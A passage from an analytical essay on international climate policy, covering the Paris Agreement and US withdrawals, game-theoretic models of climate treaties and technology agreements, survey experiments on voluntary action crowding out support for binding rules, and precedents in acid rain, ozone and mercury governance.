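| Canada | 17 percent below 2005 | None |
| Japan | 25 percent below 1990, with conditions | None |
| Australia | 5 percent below 2000, or more with conditions | 0.5 percent below 1990 |
| South Korea | 30 percent below the projected level | None |
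| China | Emissions intensity 40 to 45 percent below 2005 | None |
| India | Emissions intensity 20 to 25 percent below 2005 | None |

If the Partnership had been the model for these pledges, its members would probably have used its measure, emissions intensity. Only China and India did, and both had fast-growing economies, which made a fixed emissions total unattractive anyway. The four industrialized members pledged to cut their total emissions.

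At Cancun in 2010, governments formally adopted most of the Accord's contents. In Durban a year later, they decided to negotiate an agreement by 2015 that would apply to all countries. The European Union wanted it to be legally binding, India resisted, and they settled on wording that included "an agreed outcome with legal force". At Doha in December 2012, Kyoto's remaining supporters added a second period of targets, running to 2020. The European Union, Australia, Norway, Switzerland and a few others accepted them, while Russia and New Zealand joined Japan in declining. Ratifications came so slowly that the amendment entered into force on 31 December 2020, the period's last day.

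The Paris Agreement of December 2015 completed the change. Milkoreit, in *The Paris Agreement on Climate Change*, asks why governments celebrated an agreement whose core features many of them had rejected at Copenhagen. Her answer starts with the American president's need for terms that other governments will accept and that can survive politics at home. The Senate was unlikely to ratify any new climate treaty, so Obama sought an agreement that imposed no new legal obligation to cut emissions and did not need its approval. He spent the years after Copenhagen building support for it, above all in China, which announced its climate goals jointly with the United States in 2014. The European Union gave up its demand for binding targets.

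Milkoreit also credits skilful French management of the summit, a coalition of ambitious countries, and the shock of Copenhagen's failure. But the American constraint explains the form of the agreement, which skilful management cannot.

According to Biniaz, the Bush administration sought a similar agreement late in its second term, with nationally chosen, non-binding actions, commitments from major developing countries, and strong reporting. She thinks the administration failed partly because it ran out of time and partly because it lacked the credibility to draw others away from Kyoto. She was urging Americans to stay in the Paris Agreement, so she had reason to stress its Republican origins. Still, her point about credibility is awkward for critics who think the Partnership gave the world a rival model. The government that promoted that model most actively could not persuade other countries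 to accept it, and they accepted something similar only from a president they trusted more.

Older disputes are enough to explain the result. From 1997 the United States refused binding targets unless China and India also accepted them, and China and India refused them altogether. As long as neither side moved, governments could have either a binding treaty without the United States, such as Kyoto, or a wider agreement without binding targets, such as Paris. The Partnership and the Major Economies Meetings may have made officials more comfortable with self-chosen pledges, but the idea was older than either forum, and Washington's reasons for wanting it were already clear.

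### What binds governments now

Under the Paris Agreement, every member is legally required to prepare a national emissions target, submit a new one every five years, take domestic measures aimed at achieving it, and report on emissions and progress. Members are not legally required to reach their targets, and Biniaz points out that they can even revise them downwards, although the agreement encourages them to revise upwards. The Kyoto Protocol still exists, but no member has had a target under it since 2020. Most binding caps on emissions today come from national or European law.

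The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, read the duties more strictly in an advisory opinion of 23 July 2025. The judges held unanimously that governments have limited freedom to choose their targets. Each target must reflect a country's highest possible ambition and be able to contribute adequately to limiting warming to 1.5 degrees Celsius. Governments must also make serious efforts to meet it. A country may break the law by making little effort, but not necessarily by missing its target after trying hard.

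The judges also found that customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty, requires them to prevent significant harm to the climate. A state that breaches this duty may have to stop the conduct and, if a claimant can show that it caused the damage, pay compensation. Advisory opinions are not binding in themselves, and the court did not decide whether any particular country had broken the law, but national courts and future claimants can rely on its reasoning as authoritative.

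The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. President Donald Trump's first withdrawal took effect in November 2020, and President Joe Biden rejoined in February 2021. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026. That same month he ordered withdrawal from the UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved in 1992. Leaving the convention takes a year from formal notice, so the United States is still a member in October 2026 and cannot leave before January 2027. After leaving, it would have to rejoin the convention before it could return to the Paris Agreement, and American lawyers disagree about whether rejoining would need another Senate vote.

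## Whether cheaper technology makes countries more willing to accept limits

Governments that refused binding targets usually cited the cost, so a technology partnership that made clean technology cheaper could make a later treaty easier to accept. Economists have studied this idea with game-theoretic models, in which each country does what serves it best given what the others do. In some models cheaper technology leaves a treaty with fewer members, and in others it makes a larger or stricter treaty possible.

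### A treaty that no member wants to leave

The usual starting point is a simple model, associated with the Columbia University economist Scott Barrett, in which each country chooses whether to cut its emissions. Cutting costs a country c and brings a benefit b to every country, including the one that cuts. Each country cuts for its own sake if c is less than b. If c is more than b, no country cuts alone, although they may all be better off if they all cut.

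Now suppose that some countries form a treaty and decide together what to do. If there are k members and they all cut, each gets kb − c. If none of them cuts, each gets nothing. They therefore cut only if k is at least c/b, and the treaty that lasts has the smallest whole number of members that meets this condition. Economists call such a treaty self-enforcing, because no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. They borrowed this test from research on price-fixing cartels, according to Hoel and de Zeeuw (2009), in *Can a focus on breakthrough technologies improve the performance of international environmental agreements?*

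With ten countries, b = 1 and c = 5.5, the treaty has six members, and each gets 6 − 5.5 = 0.5. If one left, the other five would lose 0.5 each by continuing, so they would stop cutting and the country that left would get nothing. An outsider already gets 6 without cutting, and joining would bring it only 1 more at a cost of 5.5. A treaty of seven would not last, because if one member left, the other six would continue and the country that left would get 6 instead of 1.5.

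The table repeats the calculation for other costs.

| Cost of cutting (c) | Countries that cut | Payoff to each that cuts | Payoff to each that does not | Total payoff | Total if all ten cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 | 10 | 0.5 | – | 5 | 5 |
| 5.5 | 6 | 0.5 | 6 | 27 | 45 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 22.5 | 75 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 |
| 0.9 | 10, without a treaty | 9.1 | – | 91 | 91 |

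When cutting emissions is expensive, a treaty needs many members to be worthwhile, so each member knows that the others will stop cutting if it leaves. Cheaper technology reduces the number of members needed, so the rest can leave and still benefit. If the cost falls from 5.5 to 2.5, for example, the number of countries that cut emissions falls from six to three and the total payoff falls from 27 to 22.5. The countries cooperate less at the lower cost, even though they would gain more from full cooperation. But if the cost falls below 1, every country cuts emissions without a treaty.

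Partial progress does not always lower the total payoff. When the cost falls from 9.5 to 5.5, the treaty loses four members, but each cut becomes so much cheaper that the total rises. A smaller fall that leaves membership unchanged, such as from 5.5 to 5.1, also raises the total.

The older dispute between the United States, China and India explains the lapse of Kyoto's targets better than cheaper technology does. Solar panels and batteries did become much cheaper as the targets lapsed, which resembles the middle of the table.

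### The assumptions behind the shrinking treaty

The result depends heavily on what the remaining members do when a country leaves. In Barrett's model, they stay together and cut emissions if they still benefit from doing so. Some economists assume instead that the whole treaty collapses. Under that assumption, with c = 2.5, all ten countries would stay in, because each gets 7.5 inside the treaty and nothing after a collapse. The Kyoto Protocol's first period fits Barrett's assumption better. The other members kept their targets after the United States refused to join, and most continued after Canada withdrew.

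In the simple model, a country cuts emissions by a fixed amount or not at all. Bård Harstad's survey *On International Cooperation* (2024) describes a common alternative, in which countries choose how much to cut and the cost rises with the square of the amount. At most three countries then join the treaty, whatever the technology costs. Cheaper technology makes the treaty stricter without changing how many countries join. If the technology becomes half as expensive, the same three countries cut twice as much.

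Both versions also assume that countries are identical, that outsiders face no penalties and that members get no rewards. A reward could change the outcome. In the ten-country example with c = 2.5, a member that leaves a large treaty saves 2.5 and loses 1, for a gain of 1.5. If the members shared a technology worth more than 1.5 to each of them, none would gain by leaving, and all ten could stay in. This works only if outsiders cannot get the technology.

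### Technology that becomes cheaper as more countries use it

Barrett (2006), in *Climate Treaties and "Breakthrough" Technologies*, asked whether governments would do better to negotiate over a new technology than over emissions. In his model, as Hoel and de Zeeuw describe it, countries first pay for a fixed amount of research and then decide whether to adopt what it produces. The research may well get done without a treaty, because if every country's contribution is needed, none wants to pay less and see the project fail. Adoption is harder. If the technology costs each country more than that country gains from using it, a treaty to adopt it will attract as few members as a treaty to cut emissions.

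The exception is a technology with increasing returns, which becomes cheaper or more useful as more countries adopt it. De Coninck and colleagues mention that manufacturers' costs fall with experience and that some products work better when other people have compatible ones.

Suppose that adopting a technology brings each of the ten countries a benefit of 1 and costs each adopter 5.5 divided by the number of adopters. A fifth adopter would pay 1.1, so it would hold back, but a sixth would pay about 0.92 and gain. Once six countries have adopted the technology, the other four also gain by adopting it, and the cost falls to 0.55 each. No country then wants to abandon it. But the countries could also remain with no adopters, because the first would have to pay the full 5.5.

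A treaty can get countries past that point by taking effect only when six have ratified it. No country then risks adopting the technology alone, and the treaty needs no penalties. This is the most favourable case for a technology agreement, but it requires governments to commit to adoption. If they only shared information about the technology, each would wait for the others to adopt it.

In conference slides, Barrett (2022) still argued for technology standards, fuel standards and strategic research. He cited an estimate that Kyoto had cut domestic emissions by 7 percent in the countries with targets but had "at best no effect" on global emissions, because of trade. He also cited an estimate that the Montreal Protocol had reduced greenhouse gases by four times as much as Kyoto had aimed to. That comparison supports his doubts about emission caps more than it supports voluntary partnerships,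 because the Montreal Protocol is a binding treaty.

### Making research the subject of the agreement

Countries have less reason to free-ride on a research agreement than on an emissions treaty if much of the benefit goes to those who take part. *Economic and environmental effectiveness of a technology-based climate protocol* (Buchner and Carraro, 2004) examines what would happen if such an agreement replaced emission targets altogether, using a model in which technical progress responds to policy and spreads between countries. It finds that cooperation on technology is more likely to be self-enforcing than cooperation on emissions, but might not cut emissions enough without any commitment to control them.

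A pure research agreement is stable partly because it requires less of its members than binding emissions limits would. A country that develops a more efficient process can use it to reduce emissions or to produce more, and the agreement does not specify which. A large and lasting membership is therefore weak evidence that a technology agreement is working.

Hoel and de Zeeuw are more optimistic than Barrett about agreements on research. Barrett assumes that the cost of adopting the technology is fixed, while they assume that more research lowers it. In their model, countries decide whether to join the treaty before they decide how much research to fund.

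Their numerical example has 20 countries because the 20 largest emitters, counting the European Union as one, produced 88 percent of energy-related carbon emissions in 2005. Each country that adopts the technology gives every country a benefit of 1. The adoption cost is 225 divided by the total spent on research. If the countries spend a total of 225, adoption costs 1, and every country is willing to adopt without a treaty. The research totals for the two treaties in the table follow from their formula.

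| Outcome | Countries that adopt | Total research spending | Average net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty, but every country funds research | 20 | 225 | 7.75 |
| Smallest treaty that pays for itself | 10 | About 47 | 5.26 |
| Largest stable treaty | 16 | 60 | 10 |
| Best possible outcome | 20 | 67 | 13.29 |

The treaty of 16 is stable because its members have a tolerable alternative, which is to go back to funding research separately. Each member gets 8.5 under the treaty. If one left, the other 15 would get only about 7.25 each by continuing, so they would dissolve the treaty. The country that left would then get 7.75, less than it had as a member.

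In this example, 16 countries adopt the technology under the treaty and the other four go on polluting, whereas all 20 adopt it when they fund research separately. The treaty still raises the average benefit because it avoids very expensive research. If the relation between research and cost were different, the members might invest enough for everyone to adopt.

The result also depends on governments trusting one another to fund research without a treaty. Each would have to spend 11.25, and the model has another equilibrium in which none spends anything. If governments expected that outcome, a country could no longer count on 7.75 if the treaty collapsed, and the stable treaty would shrink to ten members.

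Jaakkola and van der Ploeg's *Non-cooperative and Cooperative Climate Policies with Anticipated Breakthrough Technology* found that when research spreads too easily between countries, they free-ride on each other's research as well as on each other's emission cuts. Rubio's *Sharing R&D Investments in Breakthrough Technologies to Control Climate Change* modeled a technology that eliminates emissions completely. It found that a treaty including every country is stable if climate damage is severe enough to justify developing the technology and if spillovers between countries are not very important.

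Other economists have kept the emissions cap and added a technology treaty. In a model by Gersbach and Riekhof, revenue from auctioning emission permits increases the payments inventors receive for licensing their technology. Under plausible conditions, this produces more innovation and lower emissions than permit trading alone. This design is similar to the combination of a carbon price and research support that de Coninck and colleagues recommended.

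### What countries do while they wait for a treaty

In the models so far, countries invest in research for its direct benefits. A government that expects to negotiate emission caps also has to consider how its investments will affect its bargaining position. *Climate Contracts* (Harstad 2012) showed that this concern can lead countries to invest too little.

Suppose two countries are about to divide 100 units of permitted emissions, and each unit provides one unit of energy. If neither has renewable energy, each gets 50. If the first country has already built 20 units of renewable capacity, there are 120 units of energy in total, and an equal division gives each country 60. The first country therefore gets an emissions allowance of only 40, while the second gets 60. The first country paid for all 20 renewable units but gained only 10 units of energy, and it would gain even less if more countries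 shared the total.

A government that foresees this will delay investing until after the talks. Harstad found that a short-term agreement can leave countries worse off than no agreement, particularly if the technology is expensive and long-lasting and many countries are involved. He proposes setting strict caps far enough ahead that countries must invest to meet them. In an earlier paper, Harstad (2010), *Incomplete Contracts in Dynamic Games*, he also recommends keeping the existing treaty in force as the fallback when countries renegotiate. Countries with poor technology would then badly need new terms but have little bargaining power to get them, so they would have a reason to invest beforehand. The Kyoto Protocol had no such fallback because it set no targets beyond 2012.

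In Harstad's model, the caps come before the technology and cause countries to invest in it, which reverses the usual argument for technology first. He gets this result by assuming that governments can agree on emissions but not on investments, which are harder to verify. He also assumes that every country takes part and complies, which leaves out the problem Barrett was trying to solve.

Some evidence suggests that governments bargain in this way. Harstad's survey quotes an October 2008 New York Times report in which leaders seeking concessions argued that countries like Denmark had an advantage because they already relied more on renewable energy. Japanese business had the opposite complaint about Kyoto's 1990 base year, which Japan's sectoral proposal would have eased. But these arguments are about dividing the burden, and they don't show that anyone invested less in anticipation.

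In *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements*, Julien Beccherle and Jean Tirole (2011) argued that delay does more harm than the extra emissions of the intervening years, because governments also use the time to improve their bargaining positions. They named three effects: brinkmanship, effort substitution and raising a rival's cost. Roughly, a country that does little makes a failure of the talks more damaging for the others, and leaves them with more of the work at a higher cost. The result is high emissions even after the agreement.

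The argument has also been applied to emission permits that a government issues in advance or lets companies save for later. Once companies hold permits for future years, a strict cap for those years becomes harder to accept.

These two models imply that if the Partnership delayed binding targets by several years, the harm may have been greater than one would expect from those years' emissions alone. But both models assume a delay, so they are not evidence that a partnership caused one.

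### Later results on joining and complying

More recent work has changed some of the pessimistic conclusions. Harstad's survey describes a model he developed with Marco Battaglini in which the fear of under-investment can increase participation in a treaty. When an expected member stays out, the others sign only a short-term agreement and wait for it to return. Meanwhile every country invests too little, including the one that stayed out. This makes staying out less attractive, so more than three countries may join. Other economists have since shown that this result depends on the order of events. For example, participation can be low if countries invest before deciding whether to join.

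The same survey describes a reason to expect cheap technology to help once a treaty exists. In a model of repeated decisions, a country keeps its promise to limit emissions as long as it would gain less from breaking the promise than it would lose from the treaty's collapse. A country with plenty of renewable energy gains little from burning more fossil fuel, so it is less tempted to cheat. The best treaty may therefore require members to build more clean capacity than they would otherwise need.

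There is an exception when the main temptation is to skimp on investment. Members may then have to limit how much clean technology they build, because a country with a lot of it could not credibly threaten to start polluting again. This seems unlikely to matter in real negotiations, where countries rarely threaten to pollute more as a punishment. The general point about temptation is more useful, and it is probably the best support in these models for treating technology cooperation as a complement to binding limits.

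### Which model fits the Partnership

None of the more optimistic models fits the Partnership well. Hoel and de Zeeuw's treaty pays for large amounts of research, while the Partnership had small budgets and mostly shared existing knowledge. Barrett's exception requires enough countries to commit to adopting the same technology, and the Partnership's members made no such commitment. The compliance model requires a treaty with limits, and the Partnership set none.

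Buchner and Carraro's result comes closest to matching the Partnership's record. Countries joined the Partnership readily, none left before it closed, and it had no means of ensuring that emissions fell. However, the model concerns cooperation that produces new technology on a significant scale, and the Partnership did not produce it on that scale.

The simple model is more helpful when applied to one measure at a time. For better maintenance at Indian power plants, c can be less than b, so no treaty is needed. For carbon capture, c is far above b, and the Partnership did little to lower it. The Partnership worked mainly on measures that needed no binding commitment, and barely changed the cost of those that did. Its effect on costs therefore probably did little to make a later treaty easier or harder to reach.

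Harstad's survey also includes the argument that a modest agreement can achieve more than a strict one, but only by attracting many more members. In the version where at most three countries join, members weigh each other's interests as heavily as their own. If they give the others' interests only half as much weight, five countries join, and each cuts as much as each of the original three did. At a weight of one tenth, up to 21 countries would be willing to join. If only seven were available, each would cut less than a third as much as a member of the strict treaty, and the seven together would cut less than the three. This argument supports the Paris Agreement, which almost every country joined, better than it supports the Partnership.

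All of these models treat a country as a single decision-maker who knows the costs and benefits. Harstad makes this explicit by assuming that the government acts on its voters' behalf. Such a government would not need a technology partnership as political cover, because its voters would not mistake one for an emissions cap. Real voters might make that mistake, so even a partnership too small to affect the price of technology could affect how much they demand of their governments.

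## Whether visible voluntary action weakens support for binding rules

Voters or officials who mistake a technology partnership for a solution may press less hard for binding targets. Researchers have tested similar ideas in survey experiments, mostly with voluntary action by companies or households. They randomly choose some respondents to read or think about the voluntary action, then compare their support for a law or tax with that of the other respondents. Support fell in several experiments but changed little or rose in others.

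### Three reasons to ask for less

Voluntary action could weaken support for a binding rule in three ways. People may believe the problem is being handled, feel they have already done their share, or judge that a further rule would cost too much for what it would add.

People can reasonably decide that voluntary action has made a binding rule not worth its cost. Suppose a rule would cost $8 million a year and prevent $10 million of damage. If companies voluntarily prevent $4 million of that damage, the rule would prevent only the remaining $6 million and, if it still cost $8 million, would no longer be worth having. But if companies have prevented only $1 million of damage and the public believes it was $4 million, people will reject a rule that would still benefit them by preventing the remaining $9 million.

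Even well-informed governments may wait to see what companies do. Egorov and Harstad's *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (2017) models how companies, activists and regulators respond to one another. In the model, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays.

### When companies regulate themselves

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* whether companies can prevent strict regulation by adopting modest rules of their own. They ran experiments with voters, activists and government officials. The research covered six environmental issues, according to *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*. The conservation group Audubon helped with the study of activists, and the study of officials was a pilot for CivicPulse, a survey panel of American local officials.

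Relatively modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined. In an article for Stanford Graduate School of Business (2019), Malhotra said that companies may be trying to signal that they are solving the problem themselves. If so, the programmes weaken support for regulation mainly by leading people to believe that the problem is being handled.

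These results matter for the Partnership because organizations, not the respondents, took the voluntary action, and because activists and officials have more influence over policy than most voters. But activists do not always respond this way. The environmental groups that campaigned against the Partnership still demanded mandatory targets.

In another American experiment, conservatives and moderates became more supportive of efforts to limit climate change after reading about voluntary action by companies. The two findings are compatible, since someone can become more supportive of climate action in general without wanting a law that compels it.

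### Energy saving in Japan

After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, a Japanese campaign called *setsuden* ("power saving") encouraged people to use less electricity. In *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy when sufficient progress is perceived*, Werfel (2017) used the campaign to study support for a higher carbon tax.

About four years after the campaign, Werfel surveyed some 12,000 people. Half ticked off the energy-saving actions they had taken during the campaign. The others read either a description of it without a checklist or nothing about it, according to Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions*. People who received the checklist were about 13 percent less likely to support the tax. This is probably a relative difference, so if 40 out of 100 people supported the tax without the checklist, about 35 would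 with it.

People who completed the checklist also gave energy and the environment a lower national priority and considered individual action more important than government action. Werfel concluded that they thought enough progress had already been made. But he also told Stanford News that people who felt they had done enough did not want the government to make them do more (*Stanford graduate student finds that emphasizing individual solutions to big issues...*, 2017). That explanation is closer to a feeling of having done one's share, and the experiment does not clearly separate it from the first.

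Further surveys brought the total to more than 14,000 people. A checklist with one very easy action had no significant effect on support for the tax. But people who ticked a box saying that recycling was important were 15 percent less likely to support the tax. Agreeing that recycling is important saves no energy, so perceived progress alone does not easily explain this result.

Everyone in the main survey had lived through the same campaign, so the experiment measured the effect of reminding people about their energy saving rather than the effect of the saving itself.

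*Can't Hurt, Might Help* (Lacasse, 2017) came closer to measuring whether voluntary action weakens support for binding rules. The experiment randomly assigned some of 125 people recruited through community organizations to adopt a new environmentally friendly habit for three weeks. Those assigned the habit became more likely to contact their senator about climate change, but their support for policies to cut emissions changed little. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small decline in support. Still, people who felt they had done enough would be unlikely to contact a senator.

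### Attempts to repeat the Japanese result

In *Moderating spillover*, Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021) ran two larger US experiments to find out when such reminders reduce support for a carbon tax. The first had 3,182 participants after exclusions. A third ticked off their energy-saving habits on a list of 13, another third did the same and wrote about how the habits related to their values, and the rest did neither. All then read about a state tax of $50 a ton. Half read that individuals would pay it, at about $60 a month for the average consumer, and half that industry would pay it.

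When individuals would pay, the checklist alone reduced support slightly, by 0.16 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary). When industry would pay, the checklist made no significant difference. Who would pay mattered far more than the checklist. Among people who saw no checklist, support was nearly one standard deviation higher when industry would pay than when individuals would.

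The second experiment had 1,599 participants and used only the version in which individuals paid. About 50 percent of participants without a checklist supported the tax, compared with 45 percent of those with one, but the checklist's effect on average support was not statistically significant. A third group filled in the checklist and then wrote about how their habits related to their values, identity and views on how people should behave, and 57 percent of this group supported the tax.

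Sparkman and colleagues combined the two experiments and estimated that the checklist alone lowered support by 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly a quarter of a point on their seven-point scale. The result supports the Japanese finding, but suggests that the effect is small and depends on what the tax costs people and how they think about their own behaviour.

People who had filled in the checklist were more likely to say the individual tax was unfair because they already did many things to save resources. But in every group of the first experiment, more than 85 percent said that addressing climate change required both lifestyle changes and new policies, and the checklist did not change this belief. Those who filled it in seem to have felt that they had done their share, without believing that the problem was being handled.

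Feeling that they have done enough does not always make people less supportive of binding rules. The Institute for Public Relations, in *Does personal climate change mitigation behavior influence collective behavior*, summarizes three American surveys from 2021 and 2022, with about 1,000, 2,500 and 2,400 respondents. Reminding people of their past mitigation behaviour made them more likely to think they had done enough, but no less willing to take part in collective action. Their support for a carbon tax on companies rose, and their support for one on individuals did not change.

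Other studies did find a decline in support for climate policy. In *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support for national climate change policy* (2022), survey respondents from the agricultural sector thought about low-cost ways of reducing emissions and afterwards supported national policy less. A more recent experiment on green purchases also found a decrease in support for climate policy, but an increase in further green buying.

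### A mild policy offered beside a carbon tax

A government that can join a technology partnership is choosing between policies, not just being reminded of past efforts. Six American experiments gave respondents a similar choice between a carbon tax of $40 a ton and a "nudge". Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support for climate policies*, describes a nudge as a slight push that leaves people free to choose. In the experiments, electricity companies would enrol customers in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out.

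Respondents imagined they were policymakers. In the first three experiments, some could adopt the tax or nothing, while others could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither. The later experiments also varied which policy people decided on first. The table shows the main comparisons.

| People compared | Support for the tax when offered alone or first | Support when offered with the nudge or after it | Statistically significant |
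|---|---|---|---|
| 201 online respondents | 70% | 55% | Yes |
| 401 online respondents | 72% | 63% | No |
| 399 online respondents, with the tax's costs emphasized | 46% | 38% | No |
| 402 online respondents, with the tax's costs emphasized | 45% | 26% | Yes |
| 409 online respondents | 61% | 43% | Yes |
| 321 graduates of a public policy school | 76% | 59% | Yes |
| 379 online respondents | 70% | 60% | No |

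Support fell in all seven comparisons, and the combined effect was 0.30 standard deviations. This is more than twice the effect Sparkman and colleagues found for reminders, though the methods differ too much for a close comparison. About 44 percent of respondents supported the carbon tax whether or not they could also adopt a nudge to save for retirement, so they were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once.

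Training in public policy did little to prevent the drop in support for the tax, which was also significant among the policy graduates who took part. More than half of these graduates had held jobs that influenced public policy.

Respondents generally thought, wrongly, that the nudge would reduce pollution at least as much as the tax. In the last experiment, one group learned that the nudge would have only a small effect because most emissions came from other sources. In this group, 72 percent supported the tax, compared with 60 percent of those who considered the nudge first without this information. Support for the nudge was similar in both groups, at 79 and 82 percent.

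This is the best evidence in these experiments that people ask for less because they believe the problem is being handled. It isn't conclusive, because learning where most emissions come from might raise support for a tax by itself, and no group received that information without also hearing about a nudge. People who already knew that the tax was more effective were also less willing to adopt it when the nudge was available. Some of them may have welcomed a reason to avoid a cost.

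In the experiments, emphasizing that the tax would make heating, transport and other necessities more expensive also reduced support by about 26 points, with or without the nudge. The nudge reduced support by about 8 points whether or not the cost was emphasized, so there is no sign that it had a larger effect when the tax looked more expensive.

### From households and companies to governments

None of these experiments asked people to choose between a research partnership and a treaty. Experiments on solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, are a little closer to that choice because they concern a technological answer to climate change. Some suggest that hearing about it makes people less supportive of cutting emissions, while others suggest that it makes them more supportive, perhaps because such a drastic proposal makes the danger seem more serious.

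The Partnership required nothing of most households, so a feeling of having done their share probably had little effect on voters' views of it. Businesses might feel this more, as Keidanren's complaint about Kyoto's 1990 base year suggests, but that complaint predates the Partnership.

If the Partnership weakened support for binding rules, it more likely did so by making people believe the problem was being handled. Malhotra and colleagues found that a voluntary programme is most persuasive when everyone in an industry joins. The Partnership's supporters could point out that it included China, India and the United States, none of which had to meet a Kyoto target. But it left out the European Union, so its membership was far from complete.

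Every participant in an experiment hears about the voluntary action, but many voters had probably never heard of the Partnership. Suppose hearing about it would lower support for a treaty by 15 points, as the nudge did in the first experiment. If only one voter in twenty had heard of it, support across the electorate would fall by less than one point. That could still matter in a very close vote, but it would not explain a government's refusal over many years.

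People who did hear about the Partnership often heard criticism of it too. On the day of the Sydney launch, the BBC reported discouraging results from the Australian government's modelling. Such reports resemble the information respondents were given about how little the nudge would achieve, after which support for the tax was higher. Australian concern about global warming was also high for most of the period before the 2007 election.

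Most of the experiments recorded people's answers within minutes. Six years of reassuring announcements might have a larger effect than one survey, or people might stop noticing them.

The results for officials and policy graduates suggest that the effect is not limited to uninformed people. But both groups were answering survey questions, not negotiating a treaty. Ministers also have to consider legislatures, trading partners and industries, and the seven governments' records show how strongly these can influence a decision. The experiments therefore make it plausible that voluntary action provides political cover, particularly where public opinion is evenly divided, but they do not show that it changed any member's position on targets.

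### A more direct test

Researchers could test the effect on voters in a country whose government is deciding whether to join a binding treaty. They would randomly assign respondents to five groups, which would read about:

- the proposed treaty alone
- the treaty and a voluntary research partnership with other large emitters
- the treaty and the partnership, with accurate information about the partnership's budget and likely effect on emissions
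- the treaty and the partnership, with a government promise that the partnership is a step towards ratification
- the treaty and an unrelated partnership, such as one on medical research.

All respondents would then say whether the government should ratify the treaty, given a stated emissions cap and cost per household. They would also say whether they thought the problem was being handled, whether their country had done its share, and whether the treaty was worth its cost. The researchers could ask whether people would vote against a government that refused to ratify, offer them a chance to write to a legislator, and repeat the questions several months later. The survey would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.12 standard deviations between two groups.

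A second experiment would put the same choices to legislators, their staff and officials who work on treaties. There are too few of these people for the experiment to detect small effects, so its results would have to be combined with evidence about real decisions. Researchers could compare governments' negotiating positions before and after they joined a partnership with those of similar governments that stayed out, and check cabinet papers for the ministers' reasons.

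## Voluntary programmes that led to treaties, and ones that did not

The history of other environmental problems can show what governments do after years of voluntary cooperation, which survey experiments cannot. Governments began with joint research or voluntary programmes on air pollution, ozone depletion and mercury, and later agreed binding limits. They have not agreed a treaty on forests or methane, despite decades of voluntary work.

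### Sulphur in European air

In October 1967 the Swedish scientist Svante Odén wrote in a newspaper that sulphur pollution from across Europe was making rain and lakes more acidic. Sweden raised the issue at the OECD within weeks. Most delegates thought sulphur dioxide was a local problem that taller chimneys would solve. *Acid rain and air pollution* (Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues, 2019) reports that the Swedish delegate changed their minds by pointing out that fallout from Chinese nuclear tests had crossed continents.

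Eleven countries then studied how sulphur moved around Western Europe. They used emission records, air measurements and computer models to produce "blame matrices", which estimated how much of each country's pollution came from each of the others. Suppose 100,000 tonnes of sulphur fall on a country each year, 20,000 from its own chimneys and 50,000 from one neighbour's. Halving the neighbour's emissions would reduce that total by 25,000 tonnes, compared with 10,000 from halving its own. A government with these figures knows whom to ask for cuts and what it would gain from them.

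The study's 1977 report concluded that emissions from other countries measurably affected the air in every European country. A permanent monitoring programme, EMEP, started the same year, and in 1979 governments signed the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution. The convention contained no numerical limits, but it set up a process for negotiating them. EMEP describes its main task as giving governments scientific information for binding protocols, so the research was intended to support binding limits from early on.

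The Nordic countries, which suffered much of the damage, wanted emissions cuts. West Germany strongly opposed international action until 1982, when it surprised other environment ministers by calling on every country to tackle pollution at its source. In 1983 Sweden, Norway and Finland proposed cutting sulphur dioxide by at least 30 percent within ten years, according to AirClim's *Looking back over 40 years*. Countries willing to accept that target formed a "club", and a 1985 protocol made the target binding on those that joined, which did not include Britain or the United States.

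The binding cuts came eight years after the monitoring programme began. The monitoring made them easier to negotiate, but it probably did not change West Germany's position by itself. A German scientist had warned in 1980 that sulphur was destroying forests, and newspapers printed many pictures of dying trees. Grennfelt and colleagues call the alarms "often exaggerated", and researchers struggled to show that acid was the only cause of the damage.

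Europe's sulphur dioxide emissions have since fallen by 80 percent or more from their peak, but the treaty was not the only cause. Several Eastern European governments signed the 1985 protocol and did little to cut emissions before their heavy industry collapsed around 1990.

### Ozone

Governments moved from research to limits fastest on ozone. In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, they agreed to cooperate on researching and monitoring the ozone layer. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries had also wanted controls on CFCs, the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy ozone. The European Community resisted the controls they proposed, so the negotiators left limits out of the convention and agreed to keep talking.

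Two months later, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In 1986 DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, said it would support international limits. The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987 and required industrialized members to halve their use of the main CFCs by the late 1990s. Later amendments turned this into a full phase-out.

The United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, so American companies stood to gain if their foreign competitors faced similar rules. In 2005, American companies had no national emissions cap, so they had the opposite incentive on climate.

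Developing countries at first refused to join the Montreal Protocol because of the cost. In 1990 industrialized members agreed to set up a fund to cover the extra expense, and in return developing countries accepted a slower phase-out. Among these cases, this is the best example of technology transfer complementing a binding commitment, because countries received the money for accepting a binding limit. The fund was modest, with a budget of about $400 million for 2006 to 2008, according to De Coninck and colleagues. They warned that a similar fund for greenhouse gases would have to be orders of magnitude larger, because cheap substitutes existed for CFCs but not for most fossil fuel use.

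### Mercury

Mercury is the closest parallel to the Asia-Pacific Partnership, since the Bush administration proposed voluntary partnerships on mercury and climate in the same year. In 2003, a UN assessment concluded that mercury did enough harm worldwide to justify international action. The European Union, Norway and Switzerland wanted a treaty. The United States, Canada, Japan and Australia, which all later joined the Partnership, preferred voluntary measures, as did Russia and New Zealand (Allan, 2021, *The Incremental Approach to Governing Mercury*).

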